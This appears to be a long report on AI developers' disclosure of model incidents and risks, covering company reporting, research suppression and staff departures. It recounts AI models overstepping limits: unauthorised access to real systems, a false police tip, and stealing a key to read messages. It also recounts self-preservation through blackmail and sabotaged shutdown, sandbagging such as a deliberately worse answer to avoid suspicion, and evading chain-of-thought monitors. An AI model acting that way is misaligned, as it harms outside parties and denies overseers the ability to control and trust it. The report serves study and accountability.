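The framework is also voluntary. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting because there was no industry-wide framework with explicit standards for disclosure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, pointed out that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event. According to The Decoder, METR has urged developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the developer's own findings.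 OpenAI's framework covers part of the logging but lets the company choose the outside investigators.

Outsiders kept finding agent activity after the framework came out. On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the results of its search for agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation found unapproved edits, nearly all of them tests on pages that general readers would not see, and unsuccessful attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Heavy traffic from the agents "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

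Stan (2026) argued in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that outsiders searching the open web had exposed the agents, and that no monitoring system had. This is true of how DseWiki became public, though the June visits suggest that someone at OpenAI had already noticed. For the scattered smaller sites, poor detection is a more plausible explanation than concealment. An obscure wiki about text editors would be easy to miss, and the researchers thought their own counts were incomplete. But if OpenAI knew about DseWiki in June, it had good reason to look for other sites, and it could have searched for the same strings of text that the outside investigators later used. Choosing not to search would be strategic ignorance. No evidence shows that OpenAI made that choice, although the four people's account of resistance to a wider probe suggests it may have.

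### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has announced more of its incidents before outsiders found them than OpenAI has. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic's report, though the timing alone doesn't prove this.

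That search missed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) explained that the company had wanted to disclose quickly and had used AI agents to search the transcripts. The search missed a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet. Staff found these tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and discovered an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

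In all four cases an outside partner had built the tests, and Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and, by Anthropic's account, no others as serious.

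The January incident therefore took about eight months to become public, longer than the wiki did, but the evidence suggests that poor detection caused the delay. Anthropic published within weeks of finding the incident, notified the affected organisations and corrected its own earlier count. Only Anthropic has said when it found the incident. METR may be able to check this, because Anthropic has given it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, according to SecurityWeek. The investigation at OpenAI lasted six days. Preparing material for outside investigators exposed the incident, which shows that they can help before they start work.

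On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a fee or access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the impact had been minimal, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

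Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, saying that the organisations had asked it to and that publishing more could expose weaknesses in their systems. This is close to ordinary secrecy, not suppression, because readers learned what kinds of things the models did and roughly how serious Anthropic thought they were. But readers had to take Anthropic's word that the impact was minimal.

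One affected organisation, the Philadelphia police, had already announced that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip through their website for unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip in July, writing "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives. Anthropic told the police on October 7, two days before it published its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

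The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Poor detection probably caused part of the delay, because a single form submission is hard to spot among hundreds of millions of transcripts. The date Anthropic notified the police suggests that it was working towards its publication date, and any time it waited after finding the tip is hard to excuse. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent those weeks following a false lead in a murder case.

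Anthropic told the police and the public voluntarily, so this was not concealment of the kind that OpenAI appears to have practised in August. The lack of an industry standard does not excuse Anthropic's conduct, however. Companies may reasonably disagree about which incidents deserve a public report, but the police needed to know that the tip was false whether or not Anthropic published one.

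## What AI developers publish about their models' risks, and what they hold back

Frontier AI developers publish unfavourable findings about their own products far more readily than the tobacco and asbestos companies did. Anthropic reported that one of its models blackmailed a fictional engineer, and OpenAI said on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But journalists and former staff say that OpenAI and Google have discouraged research that made AI or their own products look bad. OpenAI denies suppressing research. Counts by outsiders suggest that developers are better at listing the risks they consider than at publishing test results.

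### Bad news that developers published themselves

In May 2025 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes one of the tests. Testers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read the company's email, where it learned that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. They then prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer shut it down. Anthropic reported a rate of 84% when the replacement shared Claude's values.

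The test forced the model to choose between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone, so the 84% is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic still drew much criticism on social media, and Goldman worried that other developers would respond by revealing less.

The next month Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. A company that publishes a bad result about only its own models looks worse than rivals that publish nothing, but it can narrow that gap by testing the rivals' models too. The cigarette companies appear to have protected one another from such comparisons by agreeing not to run biological experiments on smoke.

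OpenAI has helped outsiders study whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then did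 a coding task in which it had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish.

They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

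The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would score well. The researchers had checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and in short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. The main limits are that the tests covered only coding and that the public never used these versions of o3.

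The study also came out about 14 months after o3 was OpenAI's flagship model. A finding about an old model probably does a company less harm than one about a product it is trying to sell. But Højmark and colleagues cited signs of the problem in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected it to get worse.

OpenAI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day it launched the model. One of its main ways to catch misbehaviour is software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much this reasoning reveals. Telling Astra about such a monitor could lead it to write less reasoning, which sometimes let it escape notice. It could also underperform without the monitors detecting it when testers told it to. OpenAI warned that if future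 models' reasoning became less revealing to a similar degree, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it had found the model better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI argued that highly destructive actions would usually be obvious even without the model's reasoning. That is reasonable for deleted files, but OpenAI acknowledged that it does not hold for subtle sabotage, such as deliberately poor safety research.

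### Why a company would publish bad news

One reason companies publish risks is to gain influence. Michael Gerstenhaber, an Anthropic product manager, told Goldman that the company published its safety standards to put pressure on other laboratories, in what he called a "race to the top". A company that has described a danger in detail is also well placed to advise on laws about it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

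Publishing bad results also gives readers more reason to believe a developer's good ones, and Exxon valued its climate papers partly for the authority they gave the company. Publishing helps with recruitment too, because researchers who want to build a reputation prefer employers who let them publish.

Disclosing an AI model's risks can also advertise its abilities. OpenAI's first safety point about Astra was that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Security companies would probably pay for that ability, whereas evidence that cigarettes cause cancer didn't help tobacco companies sell them.

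These motives are much weaker for ordinary harms. Reporting that a model schemed against an engineer makes it sound powerful, while reporting that it gives biased answers or puts people out of work only makes it look bad. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on seven subjects including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of workers who label data. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers' staff indicated that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped sell the product or meet a legal requirement. This looks more like neglect than concealment, though developers have some information that outsiders don't.

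### OpenAI's economic research

The best-known accusation that OpenAI holds back research concerns one of these ordinary harms. In December 2025, WIRED reported, mostly from anonymous sources, that the company had grown more cautious about publishing research on economic damage from AI, such as lost jobs, and preferred to promote positive findings. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economics researcher Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI that September. He wrote to colleagues that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left.

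Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who managed the research, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for damage control. This put OpenAI's economists under the person in charge of its public image, but it does not show that Lehane interfered with any study.

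OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered possible disruption as well as benefits. In an internal message, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. But he said people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes because it was the leading company putting AI into the world, as well as a research institution. The message can be read as a reason to pair bad findings with solutions or to publish fewer of them.

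Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, had complained publicly a year earlier, when he left in October 2024. He wrote that the company was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. OpenAI then disbanded his team, which included an economic research group, and moved its staff elsewhere, Fortune (2024) reported. Brundage's complaint carries more weight than an anonymous one because he signed it, but it describes a slow and restrictive review and doesn't allege that OpenAI buried a finding.

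Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to publish, so the evidence does not establish outright suppression. If WIRED's sources are right, the company practised soft suppression by choosing which results to promote. For example, its economists reported that AI saves the average user 40 to 60 minutes a day, roughly 10% of an eight-hour day. Workers might use that time to do more, or employers might hire fewer people, so the finding could be presented as good news or bad. Outside economists can study job losses without OpenAI's permission, but they can't see how customers use its products.

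### Publication review at Google

The evidence about Google's review process is stronger because it includes internal correspondence. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive" topics. Its researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or software that classifies people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to present its technology negatively. After a manager asked for a more positive tone in a paper on recommendation software, the authors removed all references to Google's own products. This was soft suppression, because readers could still learn about the danger but not that it applied to YouTube.

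Around the same time, Google told the researcher Timnit Gebru and her colleagues at the company to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take their names off it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. The paper came out in 2021 and became one of the most cited in its field. Google couldn't stop Gebru's co-authors at the University of Washington from publishing it, whereas the asbestos companies had owned the results at Saranac.

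In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further tightened its publication rules. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a longer approval process. Some said the company was especially reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. One said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave other companies time to fix the flaws before publishing.

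An embargo on a new training method is ordinary trade secrecy, but delaying a paper showing that Gemini is less safe than a rival would be soft suppression, because customers would be choosing between the two products without that evidence. The reporting does not show how many such papers the rules delayed.

### Late and missing system cards

Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, weeks later. An AI governance expert called the card "meager", according to Goldman. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier and did not need one.

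OpenAI's reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1 is defensible, since it was not the company's most capable model. But when Anthropic tested GPT-4.1 two months after its release, the model resorted to blackmail in 80% of runs, so capability is a poor guide to which models need a published safety report. Anthropic's test was artificial, but so were many of the tests in the system cards OpenAI did publish.

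A more serious gap is that developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, but normally publish a system card only at release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends separate reports on internal use at regular intervals, such as every three months, with more sensitive details going to regulators or outside evaluators. Such a report would have been the natural place for OpenAI to mention its agents' activity on the German wiki, which wasn't tied to a product launch. OpenAI described its new internal safeguards in the Astra card, but only because it was releasing Astra.

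### Measuring disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals its training data or the results of its risk tests. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

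The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. That fall overstates any change in companies' behaviour, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made many others stricter. The total is also a poor measure of secrecy about risk, since a third of the indicators concern matters such as data, electricity and computing power. The more relevant indicators, on risk and mitigation, cover whether a company names the risks it considered, publishes tests of them, identifies outside testers, and shows whether its safeguards work.

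| Developer and model | Risk indicators met (of 5) | Mitigation indicators met (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 3 | 4 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 |

Companies in the same business differ widely in openness, which suggests that their managers have a choice about it. Wan and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the total scores, which ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. They suggested that IBM's business customers demand more information than consumers do.

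Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggested that results about capabilities help sell a model, while results about risks can help people sue the company.

Reporting has probably improved since then. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of the nine providers it examined published numerical safety results, and six compared them with results for earlier versions. These included xAI, which used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in earlier reporting. The two studies used different criteria, so their figures are not directly comparable.

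Published papers differ from system cards in what they show. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research, with help from an OpenAI model. They then searched titles and abstracts for subjects where AI products already in use could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered these subjects.

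Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives, but the figure for universities was only 6%. If company lawyers were the main cause, we would expect academics to have published much more on these subjects. The academics may have lacked data, because only the companies can see how people use their products. The count also left out system cards, where OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of their worst results.

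*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was specifically about the safety of AI systems interacting with each other. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. The companies may not have avoided the subject on purpose, since few people were running large groups of agents in 2024.

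### Categories of risk and actual incidents

TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* accuses OpenAI of publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances. In the Astra launch material, OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes tries to evade oversight, but it had still not disclosed the wiki incident. TNW argued that disclosing the incident would have harmed the company, unlike the general admission. TNW had not asked OpenAI for a reply.

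Specific incidents are more useful to outsiders, as the searches after the wiki's exposure showed. Companies also have more reason to hide them, because an incident has a date, a victim and perhaps a lawsuit.

The charge is too broad to describe AI developers in general. OpenAI included four examples of serious misbehaviour in the Astra card. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why an app was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to a test's answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

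Both companies published these instances voluntarily, but the instances happened in simulations or tests, where no outsider got hurt. Developers seem much more comfortable publishing what a model did in a test than what it did to someone else's website. OpenAI's silence about the wiki fits this pattern. Anthropic's 2026 incident reports are the main exception, and OpenAI has since moved in the same direction with its reporting framework.

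### How outsiders could detect selective reporting

Anyone can buy access to a released AI model and test it, so outsiders can check whether a developer's published results are typical. Tobacco companies' critics, by contrast, needed leaked documents. Suppose a developer runs 40 safety tests, finds serious misbehaviour in ten, and leaves eight of those ten out of its system card. Readers see two bad results in 32 tests, or about 6%, when the rate across all 40 was 25%. An outside group that ran ten similar tests would find three or more bad results about 47% of the time. If the system card were representative, that would happen only about 2% of the time.

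Outside groups have found plenty of bad behaviour in AI models. In May 2025 Palisade Research reported that o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, despite being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

For the Astra card, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the model through simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access. Apollo Research had three days with the model and found low rates of deception. But Astra's reasoning treated the situation as a possible test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low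 rates were not substantial evidence about how well the model would behave elsewhere. OpenAI published both sets of findings, including Apollo's warning.

These results show that developers' products have serious flaws, but not that any developer hid a result it already had. To show that, an outsider would also need to know which tests the developer had run.

Developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in mid-2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. Competitors have a strong motive to find each other's faults, but they may also hold back for fear of retaliation, which a DeepMind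 researcher gave as the reason the ChatGPT paper was blocked.

Models change after release, which makes developers' published safety results harder to check. Google, for example, offers customers a name that always points to its latest stable version of a Gemini model. *Silent Updates* found no public way to tie a provider's safety results to the version people are using. An outsider who gets a worse result than the system card therefore can't tell whether the developer reported selectively or changed the model. OpenAI partly addresses this with a dated list of changes to the Astra card, which includes corrections to some health scores and the removal of a confusing chart. The sponsors of the asbestos research had asked for their drafts back so that nobody could compare versions. But OpenAI's list doesn't let anyone check which version of Astra they are using.

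The most direct remedy is for developers to commit to their tests in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting template in which developers would state whether they ran a test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and who received the results at each stage. It also suggests pre-registration, in which researchers record their plan before they see any results. Publishing the plan could spoil a safety test, because the model might learn about the test in training. A developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan that would change if anyone altered a word. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches.

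Drug companies have to register many clinical trials before they start, partly because some companies had published only the favourable ones. A similar rule for AI would expose a developer that registered 40 tests and reported only 32, but not one that ran the other eight without registering them. Usually only the developer's own staff would know about those eight tests.

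## Staff at AI developers: job changes, professional networks, departures and dismissals

If an AI developer runs a safety test and leaves the result out of its system card, usually only its own staff can tell anyone. They are freer to do so than company scientists were in the older industries, because they can find new jobs easily and know people at rival developers and outside evaluators. Some took the work because they worry about AI. But shares make up much of their pay, and in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to their contact with outside safety groups. Most of those who have left publicly have given general warnings, and very few have revealed a finding their employer had hidden.

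### How many people have to keep the secret

Suppose n people know of a bad finding, and each has an independent chance p of revealing it at some point. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5%, which is an invented figure, the chance depends heavily on n.

| People who know | Chance that at least one reveals it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 63% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 2.5% |

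In the earlier example of a company with a harmful product, hiding a bad result cost less than fixing the product only if the chance of a leak was below about 8%. So the company would gain from hiding the result if 16 or fewer people knew about it.

A company can protect a secret by telling fewer people or by making each of them more reluctant to talk. Halving the probability that each person discloses it has almost the same effect as halving the number of people who know. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but in practice one resignation can encourage others to speak, and one dismissal can frighten a whole department.

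At AI developers, many people often know about the same research result. Those who test a model, train it, write its system card and approve its release may all see it. Many of them also have strong views about safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had each worked on AI safety for years before joining.

### Moving between developers

An AI safety researcher who leaves one company can do almost the same work at a rival. By contrast, after Philip Morris closed Victor DeNoble's laboratory in 1984, other cigarette companies were unlikely to want a psychologist who had shown that rats would work for nicotine. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after accusing OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).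 Another senior OpenAI safety researcher, Andrea Vallone, left for Anthropic in January 2026 (Brandom, 2026, *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*). That same week, three founding staff of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, returned to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. In May 2025 it estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. At OpenAI's rate, about ten of 30 recent hires would leave within two years and take what they knew with them. These figures predate the agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed who leaves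 and why.

California law makes it easier to change jobs because it voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which forbid staff from joining a rival for some time after they leave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. British courts will enforce such a clause if they consider it reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and paid them during that time. Google replied that it used the clauses selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. A researcher facing a year away from the field has more reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

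Staff also have contacts at the bodies that check developers' work. According to their own letter, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research. The three had started a cross-industry paper on how to keep a model's written reasoning readable. Cigarette companies appear to have secretly agreed to avoid biological tests, but an industry whose researchers collaborate like this would struggle to keep a secret agreement to avoid a subject.

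When staff move between AI developers, knowledge of risks spreads much more within the industry than outside it. They still owe their old employer confidentiality, and a rival that hears about a flaw may fix its own model without disclosing the flaw.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that this promise existed. Staff who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned through their time at the company. Companies usually take back only the unvested part when someone leaves.

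Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He risked losing about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns about AI. His posts on the online forum LessWrong helped bring the agreements to light.

The secrecy clause probably did more harm than the ban on criticism, because nobody could mention the agreement and former employees' silence therefore looked like satisfaction. If outsiders had known that these people stood to lose a lot of money by speaking, they could have disregarded the silence.

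Within days of the Vox report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise, except where the promise was mutual. AIWI cites a LessWrong post that counted more than 500 former staff under such agreements and only five publicly confirmed to be free of them. The count of five is a poor measure of how many people OpenAI released, since most had no reason to announce their release.

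The threat could deter criticism even if the company never carried it out, because someone deciding in 2023 whether to criticise OpenAI could not have known that it would back down.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the dismissals of 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies held important information about risks and had little obligation to share it. They asked the companies to do four things:

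- not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- allow staff to discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

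OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks that April, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing anything sensitive, and that the company objected to a line about its planning dates for very advanced AI. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was weak. By his account, staff told him the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure. Mowshowitz covered this dispute, the letter and the exit agreements in *OpenAI #8* (2024).

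Kokotajlo believed the pressure also affected research. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had left. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of such AI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He acknowledged he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

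### Resignations and a petition in 2026

The public departures of 2026 began in February, when at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).

KFGO, an American radio station, reported that week that a researcher had quit OpenAI because she thought advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users. OpenAI also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

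Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI. On September 8 he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to leave.

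The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's warning with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support one bill. The speaker of New York's city council also invited him to testify at a hearing on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

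Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tobacco scientists who held similar views about cigarettes mostly wrote them in confidential memos.

The July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the largest sign that staff can talk freely about danger in general. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures by July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The dismissed researchers count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories, or about a third.

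Signing the petition carried little risk, because junior employees who signed were agreeing with their leaders, including OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Anthropic's chief executive. The petition is good evidence that concern about AI is common at these companies, but it isn't evidence of how staff would act if they knew of a finding that management wanted to hide.

### Do people who leave reveal hidden findings?

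The technology newsletter Platformer made this complaint soon after the "Right to Warn" letter, in an article headlined *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The article sympathised with insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, but noted that the harms from language models over the previous year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". The best-known departures since 2024 mostly support the complaint.

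| Person | What they made public | Did it reveal a hidden danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety. | No specific one |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 (dismissed) | He had warned the board about weak security after a serious security incident. | Yes, though not in a model |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI used secret exit agreements, and Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board. | He revealed hidden practices, not a research result |
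| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI limited what he could publish. | No specific one |
| OpenAI researcher, February 2026 | Advertising could manipulate users. | No, OpenAI had announced the advertising |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | The world was in peril. | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Developers were racing and taking reckless risks. | No |

The first exception is Kokotajlo's account of the test in India, which Microsoft denied and then confirmed. The second is a breach at OpenAI, which Aschenbrenner had already alluded to in an interview when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. The *Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023, and that the company had told its staff and board but not the public.

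Insiders who stay anonymous reveal more detail. AIWI collected 16 cases of anonymous insiders raising concerns through journalists from March 2025 to February 2026. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety tests for its flagship models from months to days and had run some of them on earlier versions than the ones it released. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request, which was direct evidence of harm. xAI had filed no reports to the US clearing house for such material in 2024.

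Most of the anonymous cases that AIWI describes concern company decisions, such as a contract, a policy or a shortened test schedule, and few concern a finished study that the company withheld. AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side, so the collection cannot show how often staff speak up. AIWI found that every named case led to some change at the company, but this probably reflects how the cases were selected, since insiders who were ignored are harder to find.

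The warnings may be general because developers hide few findings. They publish a lot of bad news, and Coxon feared systems that don't exist yet, which no company could have tested. Brundage gave another reason for speaking from outside, telling readers that people often dismiss warnings from within the industry as hype, Fortune reported. An ex-employee can therefore be more persuasive without revealing anything new.

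Confidentiality is another explanation. Former employees can give opinions about the industry's direction without breaking an agreement, but disclosing a test result might break one, so their public statements include only part of what they know. The German wiki incident suggests that these omissions matter. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI officials knew about the incident for weeks, but no employee revealed it before outside researchers did. An employee's quiet departure is therefore weak evidence that a company has nothing to hide.

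### The dismissals of October 2026

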